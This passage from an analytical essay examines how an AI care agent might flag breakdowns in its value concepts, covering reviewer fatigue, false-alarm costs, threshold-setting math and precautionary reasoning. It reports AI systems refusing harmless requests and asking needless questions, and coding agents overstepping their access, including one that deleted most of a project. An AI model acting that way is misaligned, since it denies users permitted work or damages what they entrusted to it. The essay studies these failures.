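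The interviews suggest that an approval log is hard to interpret because people approved some requests only because they were tired, in a hurry or working in a protected environment where little could go wrong. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. A care operator that trained the agent on reviewers' approvals could make the same mistake and teach the agent that an outdated directive always takes priority.

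*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. It identified a problem with user review in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a sound decision. A few reports involved both problems. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

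The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem from fatigue, because better-rested reviewers would still approve many such requests. A prompt shows the text of a command, which may not reveal what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, and the user would have to open the script to find out what it changes.

These counts can't measure how often review fails, because people rarely report publicly that a prompt saved their files. The users in the reports also usually found out what had gone wrong. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. Some of this must be selection bias, since people can't report damage they never discover.

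Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than the number of prompts. They say that "oversight degrades the overseer", and give two main reasons. First, users must police the agent while trying to finish their own task, so each prompt delays that task. Second, users lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators with less practice, and so less able to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could shape later agents.

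This position paper takes much of its evidence on lost skills from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and does not measure how developers' judgement changes over months of approving commands. The argument about two jobs applies less to the care agent, whose reviewers have no task of their own waiting on their answer. The argument about skill could apply more strongly, because someone who learned to judge patients' wishes by talking to patients might slowly lose that ability after years of seeing only flagged files.

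### Requests that look harmless

Anthropic's testers could have recognised the dangerous command by reading it. In two other experiments, people approved many requests whose problems were harder to see, even without a long run of routine prompts first.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has built the file from the full invoice records. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt:

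| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

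Half the requests were bad, so rarity cannot explain the 55%. The volunteers lacked the information they needed, and most of the improvement came from giving them more of it. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance, because the interval around the estimate included the possibility of no effect. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers with the consequence statement approved seven of 30 forbidden requests, the same number as those with the log.

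People can disagree about whether an action is acceptable even when it is clearly described. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them.

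The 34 people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. They blocked the seven excessive actions about 60% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94% of the time. 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. About a third approved each of the other five excessive actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

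In a second group of 44, a model first reviewed the actions and passed only ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. This raised the precision of the prompts from 39% to 70%, far above anything the care agent's detector achieves. These participants still blocked only 54% of the excessive actions. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so we can learn little about fatigue from this result. But it suggests that better precision may not help when people don't see what is wrong with a request.

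A third group, of 35 people, wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. In total they blocked about 40% of excessive actions, the lowest share of the three groups, although Yan assigned some of them after the random assignment had ended. All three groups reported a strong sense of control. Telling the care agent to ask whenever a concept breaks down likewise only postpones the decision.

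Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as excessive if the task did not require it, but a participant might have welcomed the call to the airport. Similarly, what a patient asked the care agent to do may differ from what the patient would welcome.

Software also has trouble telling how far permission extends. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent treats this as permission to overwrite part of the project's shared history. The concept "what the user agreed to" works well for ordinary tidying, but here the agent has applied it to something the user may never have considered.

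An approval prompt about the woman with dementia and pneumonia might read "withhold antibiotics, as the patient's advance directive instructs". It has no obvious warning sign, such as a command to delete a database. A careful reviewer who checked the directive would find that it does refuse antibiotics, and might then approve the request more confidently. To notice the breakdown, the reviewer would also have to find out what the woman wants now and question whether the directive should still decide her treatment.

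To test care reviewers the way Anthropic tested its participants, an operator would need requests that everyone agrees involve a breakdown. Those would tend to be the easiest to recognise, so reviewers could catch nearly all of them and still approve the refusal of the woman's antibiotics.

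## What too many flags do to the agent

Even if reviewers examined every flag carefully, false alarms would still slow the agent down. An agent that stops too often finishes little, and one that avoids every uncertain situation may find nothing it can do. This paralysis loses useful work and causes harm through delay. Engineers who try to reduce it can also make a system respond too late to a real danger.

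### Stops add up

So far the care agent has settled each request in a single step. Suppose it also arranges patients' discharge from hospital, which takes 100 steps such as reading a record, ordering a prescription or booking a nurse, and the detector checks every step. Assume that the concept applies throughout and that each step has the same chance f of a false alarm, independent of the others. The chance of finishing a task of n steps without a false stop is then

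(1 − f)^n

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.4% | 96% | 67% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is lower than the care agent's detector achieves at its strictest setting, but it would still interrupt a third of all discharges. At the middle setting, where the rate is 5%, only about one discharge in 170 would finish without a false alarm. For 90% of 500-step tasks to finish uninterrupted, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in 5,000 steps.

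The harm from each stop depends on what happens next. If the agent waits for a reviewer and then carries on, a task has n·f false stops on average. At the middle setting that is five per discharge, and if each takes half an hour to clear, the patient goes home two and a half hours late. If a stop ends the task, the work already done may be wasted.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, as they did with the harmless Swahili conversations. In an extreme case, 5% of discharges might trigger a flag at every step and the rest none. The average rate per step would still be 5%, but 95% of discharges would finish without a stop. So when alarms cluster, the formula overestimates the chance that a typical task will be stopped. But the other 5% of patients would be much worse off, and if the trigger was their language, they would have the same trouble at every discharge.

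### Avoiding everything unfamiliar

An agent can also be paralysed without any flags if its designers build too much caution into its goals. Armstrong gives the example of an AI trained to tell happy humans from sad ones. None of the humans in its training data were robots, so the data gives it no reason not to replace people with cheerful humanoid robots. To discourage this, he proposed a "feature-preserving reward", which favours situations that resemble the training data. In its simplest form, the reward for a situation e is

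log Q(e)

where Q(e) is the probability of that situation according to the model the AI formed in training. A situation with a probability of one in 100 scores −4.6, and one with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8. An agent that adds this score to its ordinary reward will give up some of that reward to keep the world looking typical.

Armstrong thinks such a reward is almost certainly too restrictive to use. If the date is one of the features, every moment after training has a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so all the agent's options score equally badly and it has no basis for choosing. The reward would also penalise the existence of people who lack a feature that everyone in the training data shared. Armstrong suggests letting chosen features, such as time, vary freely, but each feature freed gives the agent another way to go wrong. The care agent's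 designers would have to list every harmless kind of change in advance, including new drugs, wards and forms.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a robot is cautious because it is uncertain about the reward itself. In the paper's toy world, Lavaland, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava. The robot treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted on the maps she had in mind. Those maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it.

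The robot draws a sample of rewards that fit this evidence, scores each path by every reward in the sample, and takes the path whose worst score is highest:

chosen path = argmax over paths ξ of [ min over rewards w of w·φ(ξ) ]

φ(ξ) lists the features of a path, such as how many tiles of each terrain it crosses, and w gives the value of each feature. Suppose a detour over dirt is worth 5 under every reward, while a shortcut over strange red tiles is worth 8 under one reward and −20 under another. The robot takes the detour, avoiding lava that Alice never thought to mention. It avoided lava reliably in the simplest tests, but less reliably when a classifier that had never seen lava labelled the tiles first.

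The rule takes no account of how good the short cut might be. The robot would still take the detour if every reward but one valued the short cut at 1,000 and the other valued it at 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good things it had never seen, "like a giant pot of gold". Similarly, the care agent might avoid a better treatment that came into use after its training.

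Worst-case planning can stop a robot from moving at all. The scores need a reference point, and one natural choice is to give staying at the start a value of zero, but the robot then tends to stay there when the sampled rewards disagree strongly. Comparing each path with typical behaviour in training worked better, but the researchers suspect this was because their test maps usually still included a familiar kind of route. An agent handling the request of the woman with dementia and pneumonia has no similarly familiar option.

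Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer further questions to be an important part of the solution. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines these questions with cautious planning in simulated worlds where new features keep appearing. The designer's answers can make the agent less timid, but each new feature can prompt another question.

Armstrong proposes that an agent become this cautious only when a concept breaks down. That limit is sensible, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on the detector's false-alarm rate. At the middle setting, the care agent would be too cautious with about 500 sound requests a day.

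### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd may stop because every way forward looks unsafe, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the "freezing robot" problem.

A robot can get stuck in a crowd when it predicts each person's path separately and then looks for a route that avoids them all. The further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where each person might be. For instance, if every second adds an independent error of about 30 centimetres, the typical error is 60 centimetres after four seconds and 90 after nine. In a dense crowd, these areas soon overlap and leave no gap for the robot.

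*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it predicts every individual path perfectly, so the better predictions that several research groups tried to provide are not enough. If three people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder and it assumes they will continue exactly as they are, it finds no way through, although in reality they would move apart to let it pass. Trautman argues that the robot freezes because it treats people as obstacles that never react to it, whereas people get through crowds by making room for one another.

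His remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The probability of a whole set of paths is

p(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

The factor ψ is small if any two paths come too close at the same moment. A path on which someone steps aside may be slightly unlikely on its own, but a combination of paths that includes it is far more likely than one that ends in a collision. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, observes what people do and recalculates.

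In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared planners for a robot crossing a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs of about six metres. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering by remote control when there was nearly one diner per square metre. Signs warned diners about the robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres of it. These precautions may have made people more careful, but they applied to every planner, so they probably don't explain the difference.

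The result also suggests that a more evasive robot isn't necessarily safer. In one run, a robot whose planner did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

The care agent could freeze for a similar reason if it treated every possible objection from the patient, the family and the doctors as fixed. A daughter might readily explain what her mother meant, or a pharmacist might correct a dose. An agent that allowed for such responses could go ahead with some requests that otherwise look too risky. But a robot that expects people to make room can hit someone who doesn't. The woman with dementia may never learn what the agent has decided, so she may be unable to object, unlike a pedestrian who can see the robot coming and step aside within a second.

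### Refusals and unnecessary questions

In language models, the most familiar form of paralysis is refusing harmless requests. XSTest, the first test devoted to the problem, used 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. OR-Bench later used 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave such prompts to six models and found the older tests close to saturated, so they are now of little use for evaluating leading models.

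Refusals remain common in some specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks. Each task has three versions, with a protein from a harmless human source, a worrying pathogen, or a source with clear potential for misuse, such as a toxin. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless versions of the prompts (false alarms) from its rate on the most dangerous versions (hits), because the overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses the right things. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus because it refused more harmless requests without getting better at detecting dangerous ones. On a subset of 12 harmless prompts, it refused 91.7% of the time. Almost all refusals by Anthropic's models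 cited safety policy, and the researchers think they came from standard templates rather than the model's judgement of each case.

Counting every refusal of the most dangerous versions as a hit is debatable, because all the prompts described legitimate research. But some models clearly refused too little. On 15 separate prompts that any safe model should refuse, three models each refused only one of 75 attempts. An operator who chose a model just for its low refusal rate might end up with one of these three.

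A refusal does more damage when the model runs a chain of tools, because refusing any step ends the whole chain. In an earlier test of protein-design agents that Weidener and colleagues cite, three of six models refused every task. The formula for independent stops would have predicted failures scattered across all six models rather than such extreme clustering.

Agents also interrupt people with unnecessary questions. *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing instructions, counts a question as redundant if the agent has already asked it, and as unnecessary if the user has already supplied the answer. It also checks whether agents that ask at least three questions improve their work enough to justify asking.

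When computer-use agents operate websites and other software for a person, many of the questions they ask are unnecessary. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 74 tasks for simulated users who described what they wanted in their own words. The agents averaged fewer than one question for every four runs, but only 24% of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to the requirements.

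An agent that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask about the right things. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 asked nearly five questions per software task, but only 26% of them addressed a real gap in the instructions, and they covered 35% of the gaps. On database tasks it asked about as many questions, but 54% addressed a real gap, and they covered 61% of the gaps. The number of questions also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 per database task, while one of the OpenAI models asked only one.

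*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on phones, shows the same trade-off as setting a detector's threshold. Without a separate stage for questions, even the best agents requested only 44.3% of the information they could get only by asking. Adding that stage led agents to request more of the missing information and complete more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions were necessary.

These tests suggest that current agents often ask too few questions and also ask the wrong ones. A designer who responded to complaints by cutting the number of questions would make the first problem worse. The tests mostly concern missing details, such as a budget or a date, which a user can supply in a sentence, so they provide little evidence of how often agents would ask about a broken value concept.

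### One second without braking

Paralysis can also lead to misses when engineers try to prevent it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds:

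| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around it |
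| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and recognised an emergency, but withheld braking |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it always predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

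Uber had deliberately programmed the car to wait one second before braking after it recognised an emergency, while the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. The company told investigators it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the software did not alert the operator when the second began.

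The delay was not the main cause of the crash. By the time it began, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within Uber's braking limits, although braking immediately would have slowed the impact. Uber had also chosen not to let the software brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes NTSB findings that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

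After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed and could brake hard to reduce an impact. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* reports that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the collision. If so, better tracking would have gained far more time than removing the one-second delay.

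Even so, the delay shows how concern about false alarms can weaken the response to real ones. Its effect on the car was roughly like that of users switching off a coding agent's prompts. A short delay can work well for an oxygen alarm, but the one in Uber's software took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The repeated changes of classification were a sign that the software's categories did not fit a person pushing a bicycle. A detector that measured disagreement between the categories might still have missed the problem. For most of the approach, "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" all led to the same action, driving on, so Armstrong's score would have stayed at zero. The software never applied the label "pedestrian", the only one that called for braking. A detector that reacted to unstable labels could have slowed the car much earlier, but it would also have slowed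 it for every harmless object that was hard to classify.

### When waiting does harm

For many computer tasks, the safety of a stopped agent is a good reason to accept all these drawbacks. If a coding agent waits an hour before deleting a database, its user loses an hour but keeps the database.

Some apparent failures are stops the user wanted. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, a simulated older user asked an agent to confirm a fixed price before sending a job offer. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the automatic check failed it, but the user gave it five out of five. Requested stops like this made up 11.2% of the cases in which agents lost points. Studies that count every unfinished task as paralysis will overstate the problem.

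The argument for stopping fails when harm continues while the agent waits. The near "hard stop" on prescribing, for example, delayed treatment that four patients needed. At the middle setting, one reviewer would need a whole working day to clear the care agent's flags. If one in 100 of the wrongly flagged requests was urgent, false alarms would delay about five urgent requests a day, while the detector would catch nine or ten breakdowns.

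Stopping may also settle the question the agent was supposed to leave open. If the care agent does nothing about the woman with pneumonia, she gets no antibiotics, as she requested in her directive. The agent has in effect chosen the directive over her present wishes, and if she dies before a reviewer reads the flag, nobody can reverse that choice. Starting the antibiotics while the reviewer decides would keep her alive long enough for someone to consider both readings, but she would receive, for at least a few hours, the treatment she had refused in advance.

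## Setting a threshold when a miss is catastrophic

A missed breakdown can do far more harm than a false alarm, which seems to call for a very low threshold. How low depends on the consequences of each error and on how much anyone can know about breakdowns that have not happened yet. To keep these questions separate from fatigue, we assume that reviewers never tire, examine every flag carefully and recognise every real breakdown among them.

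### The expected-cost rule

The comparison that showed when a flag is worth examining also shows when a request is worth flagging. Let p now be the probability that a particular request is a breakdown, F the cost of handling a flag, including the delay, and M the loss from a miss. Flagging costs F whatever the reviewer finds, and letting the request through has an expected loss of p·M, so the operator should flag it when

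p > F/M

If F is $5 and M is $5 million, the operator should flag every request that has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being a breakdown. The base rate is one in 1,000, so an average request is a thousand times above that limit, and the detector needs strong evidence that a request is sound before letting it pass.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how radar operators and others pick out signals from noise, states the same rule in terms of a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing a particular score in a breakdown, divided by the probability of seeing it in a sound request. With b as the base rate, the operator should flag a request when

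likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × F/(M − F)

For the care agent, the right-hand side is about 0.001, so a request goes unflagged only if its score is at least 1,000 times as likely to come from a sound request as from a breakdown.

The next table applies the rule to the detector with an AUROC of 99% and the same bell curves as before. A flag costs $5 throughout.

| Loss from a miss | Flag when p exceeds | Sound requests flagged | False alarms a day | Average time between misses |
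|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 500 | 2 days |
| $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 1,720 | a week and a half |
| $500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 4,030 | 12 weeks |
| $5 million | 1 in a million | 68% | 6,750 | 3 years |
| $500 million | 1 in 100 million | 97% | 9,670 | 2,000 years |

The top row is the detector's middle setting, so that setting makes sense only if a miss costs about $5,000. If a miss costs $5 million, the best threshold costs about $38,000 a day, $34,000 for handling flags and the rest in expected losses from misses. The middle setting would cost $2.5 million a day. Having people check all 10,000 requests would cost $50,000, so even this excellent detector saves less than a quarter of that.

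As M grows without limit, F/M falls towards zero, and the rule flags every request that has any chance of being a breakdown. No detector that has learned from a finite number of cases can justify a probability of exactly zero, so if the operator treats a miss as infinitely bad, the rule flags everything and the detector is useless.

The bottom rows also depend on the far tails of the bell curves, which nobody could check. If one breakdown in 1,000 looked exactly like a sound request, the average time between misses in the last row would fall from 2,000 years to about nine years.

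### Limits and budgets

An operator who doesn't want to put a price on a death can instead set a maximum miss rate and choose the threshold with the fewest false alarms within it. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other use of the same evidence gives fewer false alarms at the same miss rate than a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. For the care agent, a maximum miss rate of 1% leads to the most sensitive of the three earlier settings, and a maximum of 0.1% means about 4,200 false alarms a day.

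Setting a maximum miss rate still implies a dollar cost for a miss, even though that cost is never stated. If each flag costs $5, a 1% miss rate is the cheapest choice only if a miss costs about $47,000. Anyone who thinks that is too low for a patient's life also has a reason to reject the 1% limit. A maximum miss rate also doesn't account for how common breakdowns are. At 10 breakdowns a day, a 1% miss rate means one miss every ten days. If a change in the law on advance directives raised that to 100 breakdowns a day, the agent would miss one every day and still meet the limit.

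The operator can also set the threshold by the number of flags that reviewers can handle. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flag can check 480 in eight hours, so the operator could send that reviewer the 480 highest-scoring requests each day. The detector then only has to rank requests correctly, and its probabilities don't have to be accurate. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the operator should rank requests by p·M instead of p. A 0.1% chance of a wrongful death would then come before a 50% chance of a misdirected letter.

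On an ordinary day this budget would catch nine or ten of the ten breakdowns. But if the change in the law caused 1,000 breakdowns in one day, it would miss at least 520. A harmless novelty, such as a redesigned form, could also fill the budget and push real breakdowns out of it. The budget keeps the workload steady by letting the number of misses vary, but when a miss is catastrophic it is better to limit misses and let the workload vary.

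### Guarantees from known breakdowns

To calculate a miss rate, the operator has to know the distribution of scores the detector gives to breakdowns, but in practice has at most a collection of past breakdowns. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to set a threshold from such a collection without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

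Suppose the operator has n known breakdowns and wants to miss at most a share α of future ones. For each possible threshold, the operator counts how many of the known breakdowns the detector would miss. The method then picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses the next breakdown. With 500 known breakdowns and α at 1%, the chosen threshold can miss up to four of them. With 99, it can't miss any. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies, so the method falls back on the most cautious setting, which for a detector means flagging everything. An α of one in a million would require 999,999 known breakdowns, which the care agent would take about 274 years to encounter.

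In return, the operator gets a guarantee that the chance of missing the next breakdown is at most α. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels in images of the gut. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, checked it on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, which means many splits must have gone slightly over 10%. The guarantee covers only the average, so it can hold even if nearly all the misses fall on one group, such as patients with dementia.

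The proof requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this. *CARE* (2026), which uses the method to limit invented content in medical summaries, makes the stronger assumption that documents in use come independently from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. *ReCIRC* (2026) also assumes that the data used to train a model is independent of the data used to set its threshold, so an operator with 500 known breakdowns can't use the same ones for both.

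If the operator knows how much more common each kind of case has become, the method can reweight the old cases and keep its guarantee. But no weight can represent a kind of breakdown that is missing from the old data. For other changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty to α that grows with the difference between the old and new distributions. If new breakdowns are entirely unlike old ones, the penalty is so large that the bound still holds even if the detector misses them all. This is a serious weakness, because the detector exists largely to catch situations that nobody foresaw.

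The method also needs a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Misses meet this condition, but delays don't, because more flags cause more delays. An operator who wanted to limit the combined harm to patients from misses and delays would therefore lose the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible.

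A detector needs a very long perfect record to show that its miss rate is very low. If its true miss rate is m, it catches all of n independent breakdowns with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After 300 catches and no misses, the operator can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. The threshold for a $5 million miss relies on a miss rate of about one in 11,000. To support that figure, the detector would have to catch about 33,000 known breakdowns in a row, which is nine years' worth for the care agent.

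Even these numbers are optimistic. Testing a detector on 300 versions of the dementia request would prove much less than testing it on 300 independent breakdowns, because it would probably catch most of the versions or miss most of them. A collection of known breakdowns also leaves out those nobody recognised, which may be the hardest to detect.

### Better safe than sorry

When data can't show that misses are rare enough, the operator might flag a request whenever a breakdown is possible. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated a similar idea, the precautionary principle, which is prominent in European environmental law. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts its weak form, under which governments can act without proof of harm. He rejects the strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if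 the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

Sunstein objects to the strong principle because it gives no guidance, not because it is too cautious. Precautions have risks too, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction "and everything in between". For example, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost more than $200 million a year and might save from five to more than 100 lives a year. Sunstein notes that large expenditures can also harm people's health, so the principle could count against the stricter limit as well as for it.

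He thinks the principle seems useful only because people consider some risks and overlook others. They notice losses more than missed benefits, for instance, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An operator who thinks of a missed breakdown as a death and a delayed request as paperwork makes the same mistake, because a delay can also be fatal.

The expected-cost rule can include that risk. Suppose there is a chance d that the delay from a flag causes a loss as large as M. Handling a flag then costs F + d·M, and the rule becomes

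p > F/M + d

However large M becomes, the threshold never falls below d, the chance that flagging a request causes a fatal delay. The operator no longer has to flag everything, only the requests where a breakdown is more likely than a fatal delay. If one flagged request in 100 is urgent, and the delay kills one in 100 of those patients, d is one in 10,000. For a $5 million miss, accounting for fatal delays reduces the care agent's false alarms from about 6,750 a day to about 1,700.

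The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different approach in 2006 and restricted the principle to cases where strong caution is plausible. His version uses maximin, the rule that the Lavaland robot followed when it took the path with the best worst score. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, maximin can reject a much better option because of an outcome that is only slightly worse and very unlikely. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would therefore apply it only when four conditions hold:

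- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A coding agent that is about to delete a database may meet all four conditions, since its user loses little by waiting an hour. The request from the woman with pneumonia doesn't meet them all, because flagging it can't guarantee an acceptable minimum if she might die before a reviewer reads the flag. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* similarly argues that when nobody knows the probabilities, eliminating the worst case causes serious problems if doing so creates high or uncertain risks of its own.

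The condition that outcomes must be realistic is also hard to apply to a detector. Hopster explains that precaution should not extend to every imaginable catastrophe, and notes that Henry Shue calls this limit the "anti-paranoia requirement". But a detector assigns almost every request some small chance of being a breakdown. Someone has to decide which chances are too small to count, although Gardiner's first condition is that nobody can estimate them reliably.

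Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. The principle therefore offers little help with difficult trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's version may not capture people's intuitions even in the central cases, and that a few separate practices from navigation do better.

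Steel also thinks that requiring a minimum level of evidence doesn't fix the strong principle, because the evidence that a precaution is harmful may reach that level too, and the principle would then recommend both for and against the precaution. He adds a consistency requirement: the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. If several precautions pass, the operator should prefer the least costly. Steel keeps the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but he lets the kind of harm, the evidence required and the precaution vary from case to case.

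Suppose the care agent's operator adopts the version "if there is credible evidence that a decision could cause an avoidable death, a person must review it first". Flagging the woman's request and leaving her untreated fails the consistency test, because there is credible evidence that the wait could kill her. Treating her while a reviewer considers the request would pass. But if the operator's version prohibits unwanted treatment instead of avoidable death, temporary treatment fails. Steel's test can therefore expose a precaution that defeats its own purpose, but the operator still has to choose which harm to guard against, which is the same question that caused the breakdown in the case of the woman with dementia.

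A more modest way to be cautious is to give bad outcomes extra weight. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is $19.80. An operator with the same preference would set the threshold slightly below F/M. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that avoiding risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than disliking unknown probabilities. It also describes versions of the principle that give more attention to worst cases without ignoring other outcomes. Such a rule would avoid paralysis if it gave the same extra weight to deaths from delay.

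### Learning when to ask

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator sets the threshold once. An agent that remembers its reviewers' answers might need to ask less often as it gains experience. An early version of this idea was "knows what it knows" learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. Their learner must either make an accurate prediction or answer "I don't know", and it can give that answer only a limited number of times.

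*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, at each step, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up quickly. If each of the care agent's 10,000 daily requests carried a one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe on any given day would be 63%.

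The agent's added risk is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want both this difference and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to shrink towards zero as runs get longer. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero. An agent can meet that standard and still cause many catastrophes, as long as they become rarer.

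Their first result is negative. In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. To prove this, they place all possible situations on a line and divide it into many short sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely never learns about most sections and has to guess there.

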